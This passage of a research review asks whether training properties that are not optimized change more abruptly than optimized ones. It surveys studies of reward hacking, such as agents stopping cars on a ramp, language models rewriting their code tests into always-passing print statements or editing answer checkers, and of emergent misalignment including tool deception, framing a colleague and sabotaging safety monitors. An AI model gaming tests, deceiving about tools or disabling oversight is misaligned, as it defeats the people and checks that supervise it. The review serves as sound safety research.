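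An abrupt change like this can still be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens N at which induction heads begin to form:

N ≈ 573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of text sequences in each training step, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling B therefore makes induction heads form about 55% later, measured in tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Text with more repeated word pairs made induction heads form more steeply, without clearly changing when they began to form. The first public checkpoint of OLMo, another open model, comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to show the change.

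*Sudden Drops in the Loss* studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and found that its training loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000 in every run. At the start of the fall, some attention heads suddenly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Scores on grammar tests jumped soon afterwards.

The researchers then added this attention pattern to the training objective, turning a side property into a target. When they rewarded the pattern, it formed earlier, but the models still had an identifiable break in both the attention pattern and the grammar scores. The grammar scores never jumped when they penalized it. They compared the timing of these changes but not their steepness, so we can't tell from this whether rewarding the pattern made it develop more smoothly.

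Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes that are averaged out in the total loss. They split the loss by example, and then by the direction in which the model's parameters moved. In a model learning three-digit addition, grouping examples with similar loss curves separated the digit positions. Splitting by direction also showed when the model learned to carry a digit. They didn't have to choose these skills in advance. The results support the explanation that total loss can look smooth because it averages over many sudden changes.

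In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They report that benchmark scores improved well after the loss on related training text had levelled off, at different times for different kinds of data. But they used only ten checkpoints, so each gap covers about a tenth of the run. They also grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly. Accuracy on each group therefore has to reach its final level at the checkpoint that defines the group, which makes the jumps look sharper.

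Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model before testing it, so the improvement might not come from pretraining alone. Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and divided grammar questions by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five of the six kinds of grammar that qualified for the test, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on phrases they had seen than on phrases they hadn't. This is reasonable evidence of delayed generalization, but the models may have seen the same grammatical rules in other phrases. The delay also doesn't show that accuracy on the unseen phrases rose more steeply once it began to improve.

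### Learning where to look

Baherwani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about what makes a skill appear suddenly. They studied ten training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They tested four skills, each with a single prompt: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They counted a skill as present once the correct token became the most probable.

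Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, while all ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters did. Larger models also tended to learn the skills earlier. Aoyama, by contrast, found that size doesn't affect when induction heads form. The results may differ because an induction head can exist for some time before a model uses it well enough to get a particular prompt right.

The researchers transplanted attention patterns from the checkpoint after a jump into the one before it. This changed only which words selected heads attended to and left the rest of the earlier model alone, yet it recovered most of the ability. The earlier model must therefore have been largely ready to do the task, and mainly lacked the ability to find the relevant words.

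Some improvement was to be expected because the researchers chose the 16 heads that had helped most on the same prompt. When they repeated the copying test with different prompts on the largest models, the sets of useful heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. This suggests a shared mechanism, though one run had an overlap of only 7%. The wide gaps between Pythia's checkpoints could make the jumps look more abrupt than they are.

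Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so the researchers also built a task that does. The network sees 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit is a sparse parity problem like Barak's, an odd-or-even count of the ones among three particular input bits. A 16 × 16 matrix A, with three ones in each row, defines which input bits matter for each output:

output = A × input (mod 2)

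A one-layer transformer's training loss on this task alternated between plateaus and sudden drops, and each drop came from learning one row of the matrix. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from attending to all the inputs roughly equally to focusing on the right three bits. The loss on the corresponding output bit fell abruptly, even though that bit was one of the 16 included in the training loss.

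The researchers then gave the network the correct pattern by adding a multiple of A to its attention scores, and it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. The effect was even clearer on a harder version, where each output depended on eight input bits. The ordinary network had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while the network with the correct pattern learned the task in under 1,000. Both networks had the same objective, but the second did not have to learn which inputs mattered.

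The number of possible patterns explains part of the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and only one way to choose all 16, and patterns that used about half the bits were the hardest to learn. Input length also matters separately. With 32 input bits, the network usually failed to learn the pattern within 10,000 steps even when each output depended on only two bits, although there are only 496 possible pairs.

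A second artificial task tested this more directly. The network predicted how a row of coloured cells would change, where each new cell depended only on a cell and its two neighbours in the previous row. With short rows, the training loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, the loss plateaued and then dropped sharply, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Helping the network attend to the right cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every row length. Changing the number of colours or rules usually had no effect on the plateau, so the plateau depended more on finding the relevant cells than on the complexity of the calculation.

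Baherwani and colleagues note that they tested only elementary skills in language models with fewer than a billion parameters. Harder skills in larger models may develop differently. In Aoyama's experiments, induction heads formed more abruptly when the training text was repetitive, so abruptness can't depend only on how hard something is to discover.

Still, small parts of a training target clearly can change abruptly. In the artificial tasks, training always scored the predictions directly, yet learning ranged from smooth to very abrupt depending on how hard the relevant information was to find. Difficulty of discovery therefore predicts abruptness at least as well as whether training scores the skill. Measuring any separate effect of scoring would require comparing scored and unscored skills that are equally hard to discover. In the closest comparison so far, Nanda's five-digit addition,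 both changed sharply.

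## Experiments that measure both the rewarded score and the intended goal

In reinforcement learning, designers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they train on something close to it. The proxy reward is the score that training raises, such as the average speed of traffic. The true reward expresses what the designers wanted, such as short journeys. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend.

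In a simulation, researchers can define a true reward, train a model only on a proxy for it, and record both. The proxy is then the property training optimizes, and the true reward is the untargeted one. Because both are average scores from the same runs, these experiments are the most direct tests of Christiano's rule. However, the true reward is not independent of the proxy, because designers choose proxies that normally correlate with what they want.

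### Larger agents and the car on the ramp

This line of experiments began with *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which trained agents in four simulated environments on nine flawed proxy rewards. Some proxies gave one goal too little weight, others replaced a goal with a related one, and one measured traffic only near a junction. The study varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment.

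As the agents grew, the proxy reward generally rose. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell through what the researchers call a phase transition, a sudden switch to a different kind of behaviour:

| Environment | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fell through a phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
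| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls cars that have to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. Stopping them raises the average speed because the cars on the highway far outnumber them and no longer have to brake. But the average journey gets much longer because the stopped cars never arrive.

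A made-up example shows why stopping is rewarded. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 28 metres per second on a highway, and a merging car would slow them to 25 and join at that speed. If the car merges, the average speed is 25. If it waits forever, the average is (20 × 28 + 0) / 21, or about 26.7. With 20 cars on the highway, stopping gives a higher average whenever merging would slow the others by more than about 5%.

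Pan and colleagues report that at these transitions "the proxy reward rapidly increases and the true reward rapidly drops". The target and the side property therefore changed abruptly together. Under Christiano's rule, we would expect the proxy to change smoothly and the true reward to change abruptly, so this result is evidence against the rule, from the study that best documents sudden reward hacking.

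The evidence is limited because the researchers set no numerical threshold for a transition and did not compare how steeply the two rewards changed. In some of their results, the untargeted property changed while the optimized one hardly did. When they let a traffic agent of fixed size choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. When they gave the COVID agent better information through more testing, it earned a similar proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward. Neither decline was a phase transition, but a developer who monitored only the proxy reward would have missed both.

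Detecting the change from outside was also difficult. The researchers tried to flag misbehaving agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector in their main comparison scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

### A gold score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a very different pattern in language models. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded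 the gold score, which the optimization did not target.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. For both methods, the researchers measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is zero at the start and grows as the probabilities of different answers move away from their starting values. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed:

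best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain over the starting model. The constant α reflects how much early optimization improves the gold score, and β reflects how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives:

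| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak comes at d = α/(2β) = 2, or about 147 answers. Choosing from more answers than that gradually lowers the gold score of the chosen one. By the formula, best-of-n sampling has lost its entire gain at twice the peak distance. Reinforcement learning still has 61% of its peak gold score at twice its own peak distance, whatever the constants.

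During reinforcement learning, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A curve that is smooth in d is therefore also smooth over training.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula for the gold score using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. They never found a formula that fitted the proxy score satisfactorily. In this experiment, the optimized score was harder to forecast than the unoptimized one, the opposite of what we would expect if optimized properties changed more smoothly.

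A property that is harder to forecast doesn't necessarily change more abruptly. The proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, and a quantity that did so throughout would have an abruptness of 0.1. In the example above, the gold score has an abruptness of 0.29 over the same range of d, but its steepest stretch is the early improvement. The steepest tenth of the later decline covers only 16% of the gold score's range, so the decline is much more gradual than the sudden drops in the traffic simulations.

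### Later tests of the smooth curve

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of three sizes directly on pairs of better and worse summaries, and used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. The formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

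More capable models don't always hack the reward more. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it, the opposite of the pattern in the traffic simulations. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both.

The single hump also has some theoretical support. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing a proxy more strongly either moves the true reward in one direction throughout or makes it change direction exactly once. This rules out repeated rises and falls, but the true reward can still drop abruptly after the turning point.

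The most recent extension asks how much preference data developers need. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the spread of true reward among responses, and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and K is large, the gain is at most 2.9σ with 3,000 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by less than half.

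The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score. Curves based on ln M, √M and M explained 99.0%, 80.3% and 57.1%. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, the √(ln M) curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. Plain ln M fit slightly better in two of the noisy settings, so the data are stronger evidence for slow, smooth growth than for the square root.

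This result has two limitations as evidence about side properties. First, for each proxy, Aouad and colleagues plotted the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimization. They therefore selected for the gold score, even though nobody trained on it, and choosing the best point on each curve tends to smooth the outcome, much as tuning does for the loss. Second, they reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train a language model on the proxy.

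### A new strategy or a gradual shift

Some simple algebra reconciles the sudden drops with the smooth humps. Suppose a system uses a hack in a share h of cases and behaves normally in the rest. Normal behaviour earns P₀ in proxy reward and T₀ in true reward, and the hack earns P₁ and T₁. On average:

proxy reward = P₀ + h(P₁ − P₀)

true reward = T₀ + h(T₁ − T₀)

If the four payoffs stay fixed, both rewards are linear functions of h. Both therefore change as abruptly as h does, regardless of which one training rewards.

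In the highway task, the hack is a separate strategy in which the car stops instead of merging. A car that half merges gets the benefit of neither merging nor staying out of the way, so h is unlikely to settle at an intermediate value. Once an agent finds that stopping earns more reward, it can stop nearly every time.

A language model choosing among ordinary answers has many intermediate options. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that has learned to favour long answers because length usually goes with quality. Optimization can lengthen answers gradually, and the gold score suffers only once the extra length stops helping. Many such features shift at once across many prompts, and the average gold score changes smoothly. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down, possibly with phase changes, if models become able to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

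The two rewards can still look very different when normal behaviour improves at the same time. Suppose P₀ rises steadily from 20 to 90 as agents get larger, and a hack then adds another 5. The hack accounts for only a fifteenth of the rise in proxy reward, so it barely shows on the graph, even if it wipes out most of the true reward. The graphs differ because the hack contributes a different amount to each total, though a developer could easily mistake this for a smooth target and an abrupt side property.

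In the extreme case, P₁ equals P₀ and the hack adds nothing. Xu analyses this tie, in which behaviour can flip while the best achievable reward hardly changes. In the traffic and COVID simulations, the proxy reward rose quickly at the transitions, so a tie probably doesn't explain them. More likely, the larger agents discovered strategies that the smaller ones had missed.

### How hacking takes over during a run

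Gradual reweighting can also produce a rapid takeover. Suppose a language model starts with a hack in 0.1% of its answers, and every training step raises the odds of hacking by the same 10%. The hack takes 49 steps to reach 10% of answers and only another 46 to reach 90%.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator based on a more elaborate version of this idea. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes, such as a test function the model could write itself. For each problem, the simulator tracks the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack, and adjusts them according to the rewards for sampled answers. Success on one problem can also change behaviour on others.

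Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when hacks would first make up half the answers of a model with 4 billion parameters, under eight training set-ups it had not seen. Its median prediction was off by 11.3%. An estimate from five real runs of the same set-up was off by 23.5%, because the timing varies a lot by chance. A rapid change in a side property can therefore be quite predictable. However, the simulator needs earlier runs with the same loophole, and the researchers used it to predict when hacking takes over, not how steeply it rises.

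Language models also switch strategies as the traffic agents did. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models rewrite the function that tested their code. In the first ten or so steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own code failed some of the checks they included. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements, which always passed. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

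The models seem to have returned to hacking because honest work rarely earned rewards. When given easier problems, one of the models kept solving them and never returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. Passing the tests was worth three points, so successful hacking raised the proxy reward as it spread. Here too, the abrupt change in behaviour came with a change in the score that training optimized.

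Warning signs may appear well before hacking does. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured when three precursors crossed a fixed threshold of 0.25. The model's ability to assess whether its answers were correct crossed it at about step 27, its recognition of what the proxy rewarded at step 47, and its reasoning about how to exploit the gap between correctness and the proxy at step 103. Frequent hacking began roughly sixty steps later and approached a ceiling near 65%.

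*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much hacking depends on a model's earlier training. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but they could also cheat by editing the file that checked the answer. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2% contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of these models went from almost no hacking to peaks of 80 to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked. The published curves are rolling averages, so the real rises may have been steeper.

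In this task, an answer passes either because it is correct or because the model has hacked the test, so the proxy reward is roughly the sum of the two rates. If correct answers fell from 40% to 5% while hacks rose from 0 to 90%, the proxy would rise by only 55 points, from 40% to 95%. It would rise less than the hack rate because the loss of correct answers cancelled part of the gain, not because training on the proxy had smoothed its rise.

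### Training on the true reward instead

The cleanest test of Christiano's rule would reward the same property in only half of the runs, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, come closest to it. They took the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations from the founding study and added a small world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In each, they trained some agents on the proxy and others on the true reward, with five runs of each kind. They also measured a base policy, an ordinary way of doing the task such as driving as people typically do. The median true rewards were as follows, with higher numbers better:

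| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all four environments, the true reward ended up further from the base policy's level when training ignored it than when training rewarded it. The distance was about 41 times as large in traffic and 18 times as large in glucose control, but less than twice as large in the other two. This is partly because the base policies were already reasonable, which left far more room to get worse than to improve. More importantly, the table gives only final values, so it shows how far the true reward moved but not how abruptly.

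Khalifa and colleagues ran a related comparison on the model that hacked most. In some runs they cut the reward for a hacked answer from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and in others they left the reward unchanged and only recorded the hacking. Every penalty brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. The penalties worked even though a hacked answer still received more reward than a failed one. But the proxy already rewarded hacks in the unpenalized runs, so the experiment compares stronger and weaker incentives to hack. It can't isolate the effect of scoring a property that training had previously ignored.

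No published experiment seems to have compared how abruptly the same property changes when training rewards it and when training ignores it. The simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues used would suit this comparison, since agents have already been trained both ways in them. The experiment would require saving those agents at frequent checkpoints and measuring how abruptly the true reward changes in each run.

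## Tool misuse and other misconduct that appears during later training

In the traffic simulations and the reward-model experiments, the proxy and the true reward were two scores for the same task. Developers also worry about misconduct outside the task. A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might start inventing answers to questions that need tools it doesn't have. If training doesn't score those invented answers, they could appear abruptly under Christiano's rule.

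Most research on such side effects concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or acted deceptively on unrelated subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that this didn't happen with models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. "Emergent" here refers to how widely the misconduct spreads, so a model could still acquire it slowly.

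*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for emergent misalignment. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including immoral ones. When the fine-tuning examples contain bad answers, playing an immoral character lowers the loss by making those answers more likely, and the model also takes on the character's other habits. The researchers found an internal "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misconduct in the misaligned models. If this explanation is right, emergent misalignment is a correlate of what fine-tuning rewards, even though no training example targets it.

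### A sudden turn inside the model

Turner and colleagues (2025) simplified the problem enough to follow it step by step. They froze the original model and trained only a tiny add-on called a rank-1 adapter. The adapter consists of two lists of numbers, one that determines when it acts and one that determines the direction in which it pushes the model's internal activity. To see whether a list, v, changes course during training, they compared its position at step t with its positions five steps earlier and later:

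turn(t) = cos(angle between v_{t−5} − v_t and v_{t+5} − v_t)

The value is −1 if the list moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it doubles back. Truong (2026) reports in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* that Turner and colleagues found the model learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of steps, and that Arnold and Lörch (2025) saw behaviour change well after the gradient's size peaked.

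These two findings are compatible. An adapter's effect depends on both its direction and its strength, so it could settle on a direction quickly and then gain strength for many more steps before the model's answers noticeably changed. An abrupt change inside a model therefore need not change its behavior abruptly.

The internal turn may also be less reliable than it first seemed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, for roughly 700 steps each. They reproduced the misalignment, and the adapter turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase. However, the turn didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and no similar turn appeared in the later phases.

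*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends claiming a phase transition only when some measurable statistic separates the two regimes and changes more sharply as the network, data or computation grows. Ideally, this statistic should differ from the score that the transition is meant to explain. The turn in the adapter is separate from that score, but a turn that appears in some phases and not others is a weak candidate for such a statistic.

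The toxic persona feature may be a better measure. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000-example mixtures of good and bad data. Misalignment appeared in their tests when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The score can therefore stay flat while something related to it changes. However, the experiment varied the share of bad data, so it doesn't show what happens from one training step to the next.

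### Artefacts that look like sudden misconduct

Part of that flat stretch could come from the scoring. Rao and colleagues had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Suppose the alignment ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls steadily from 90 to 20. When the average reaches 50, more than halfway down, only about 2% of answers score below 30. When it reaches 20, 84% do. A steady decline in the average would therefore show up as a long flat stretch and then a sharp rise in the share of misaligned answers.

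Incoherent answers can be mistaken for misaligned ones. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, moderate to high misalignment scores appeared after only 5 to 10 steps, but the models were also becoming incoherent. Once they set a limit on incoherence, less than 1% misalignment remained.

When Rao and colleagues tried to reverse the misalignment, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to be enough, and the models then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the models again.

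Wang and colleagues also report that 35 steps of training on secure code reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the data came from a different field, so an unscored property changed quickly. Still, Rao's result is a reason to check what else differed between the two sets of answers before drawing strong conclusions from the speed.

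### The task first, the misconduct later

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) comes closest in this area to a fair comparison of a target property and a side property. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two random seeds for each. About eight times in each run of roughly 40 steps, they measured how well the model had learned the trained task, writing insecure code, and how it completed 240 neutral sentences about subjects such as power, harm and deception. Another model rated the completions from 0 to 10. The researchers defined emergent misalignment as a statistically significant gap between the insecure-code model and the matching secure-code model, which excludes any general damage from fine-tuning.

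In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, with a range of 75% to 100%. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the gap in alignment stayed near zero until step 8, by which time the model had learned 93.3% of the task, and then widened sharply. Because the ratings were averages on a continuous scale, an all-or-nothing cutoff can't explain this delay.

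Misconduct appeared late in the DeepSeek run, but not necessarily abruptly, so the run is weaker support for Christiano's rule than it looks. The target made 93% of its gain in the first eight of 40 steps. For misalignment to be equally abrupt, 93% of its rise would have to fall within some eight-step stretch of the remaining 32, and Schreiber and Goldstein don't report whether it did. A logarithmic axis would also make the late change look steeper, since the first eight steps would take up 56% of the axis.

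The test's detection limit could partly explain the delay in some of the other runs. Suppose the alignment gap grows steadily from 0 to 3 points over 40 steps, and the test can only detect gaps larger than 0.6 points. The test would then first detect the misalignment just after step 8, although it had been growing since the start.

Schreiber and Goldstein measured the task with a test of insecure coding, but the training loss can keep falling after such a score levels off, as it does in grokking. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked at the loss in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. *Follow the Gradient* also describes work in which the broadly misaligned solution had a lower loss than a narrow one. Misalignment may therefore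 follow the loss, which is what training optimizes, more closely than it follows the task score.

Less optimization reduced the misconduct in a fine-tuned GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders the model's intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to 3% of its default. The alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. Most of the misconduct had therefore come from training that barely improved the task score, and a developer who watched only that score would have had little reason to stop.

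### How close the misconduct is to the task

The delay depends on what the model is learning. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned, after an average of only 38.6% of the task. No run reached 90% of the task without significant misalignment. The researchers think this is because bad medical advice is already close to what the alignment test measures, such as concern for people's safety. In the terms of Christiano's rule, the test measured something nearer to the target, and its score changed along with the target.

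They suggest more generally that behaviours similar to the trained task deteriorate first. They consider truthfulness closer than general alignment to the task of writing undisclosed security flaws, but their results only partly fit this pattern. Across checkpoints, the decline in truthfulness followed progress on the coding task more closely than the decline in general alignment did (average correlations of 0.62 and 0.07). But truthfulness clearly deteriorated first in only one of the five coding runs where both properties deteriorated. In that run, which used the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, truthfulness had begun to fall when the model had learned about 6% of the task, while general misalignment appeared after it had learned 98.5%.

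So the same kind of training can produce one side effect almost immediately and another near the end. Neither was a training target, so whether a property is targeted cannot explain this difference in timing.

The severity of misalignment also increases with model size (a correlation of 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, since only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, but the sharpness of this threshold comes largely from requiring two significant results. Llama-3.1-70B had an average alignment gap of about 1.5 points, larger than the 1.1 points of Qwen3-235B, which is more than three times its size. It was not classed as "consistent" because its gap was significant with only one seed. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 was excluded for the same reason, despite having 671 billion parameters.

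### Reward hacking and tool deception

Fine-tuning on bad examples is an artificial way to cause misconduct, since developers would rarely choose such data. Reinforcement learning is a more realistic source, because a model can discover reward hacks by itself and might then misbehave in other situations.

Wang and colleagues first rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving inaccurate answers. They report "increasing degrees of misalignment" as training progressed and describe no sudden onset, although later checkpoints also became less coherent.

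Wang and colleagues then compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same programming tasks. One had a weak grader that did not detect when the model altered the tests of its own code. By the end of training, that copy hacked about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried to hack. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so the researchers looked for subtler problems.

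One test measured tool deception, meaning how often the model confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have. A second test measured oversight sabotage by giving the model a chance to remove a safety check that stood in the way of its goal. Both kinds of misconduct increased during training in the copy that learned to hack and decreased in the other copy. A third test, with questions about events after the model's training data ended, showed no such increase for o3-mini.

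This is good evidence that hacking can spread to other misconduct, because the two copies differed mainly in the strictness of the grader. It is much weaker evidence about whether the misconduct grew gradually or in steps, because Wang and colleagues report the direction of the two trends but not their steepness, and they don't identify a jump or a threshold in either. They also don't compare the trends' steepness with that of the rise in hacking or reward, and a test of Christiano's rule would need that comparison.

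Tool deception fell in the strictly graded copy and rose in the other, though neither grader scored it. It therefore seems to have tracked whether the model was getting rewards honestly.

### The UK replication

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned reward hacking in its own training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't check this on Claude, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes.

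In one version, the prompt included a description of the loopholes and an instruction not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In the other version, the models first read about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the loopholes. The reinforcement learning prompts contained no mention of the loopholes. Both Olmo models learned to use them with both random seeds, while neither GPT-OSS model did.

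Hacking was therefore fairly reliable, but the misconduct that followed was not. For the Olmo runs that had read the documents, Golechha and colleagues report these rates:

| Run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Direct questions about alignment | Betley's questions | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
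| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The results behind the average are uneven. In the first run, willingness to frame a colleague accounts for 84% of the total, and the other five tests average only 2.4%. Changing only the random seed lowered the framing rate from 65% to 39%. For Olmo 7B, models trained the same way but without working loopholes also drifted slightly towards misconduct, which weakens the result. For Olmo 32B, training on the invented documents had already raised misconduct before reinforcement learning began.

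Golechha and colleagues ran the misconduct tests at every checkpoint in only one run, the first in the table. In the others, they tested one checkpoint, chosen by hand shortly after hacking peaked. A single measurement, even with a baseline, isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a steady rise. If misconduct lags behind the task, as it did when Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code, a checkpoint that soon after the peak may also be too early to show it. In some long runs, the model stopped hacking entirely and then learned it again, so the result could depend on which peak the researchers chose.

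The run the researchers followed throughout was one of the most misaligned. It can show how misconduct developed in that run, but the other seed ended up with such different rates that we shouldn't expect its curve to look the same. Researchers also need about 1,100 answers at each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 2% from one of 4% at the usual significance level. With far fewer, random variation alone can produce what looks like a sudden rise. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it, which would hide some of the misconduct.

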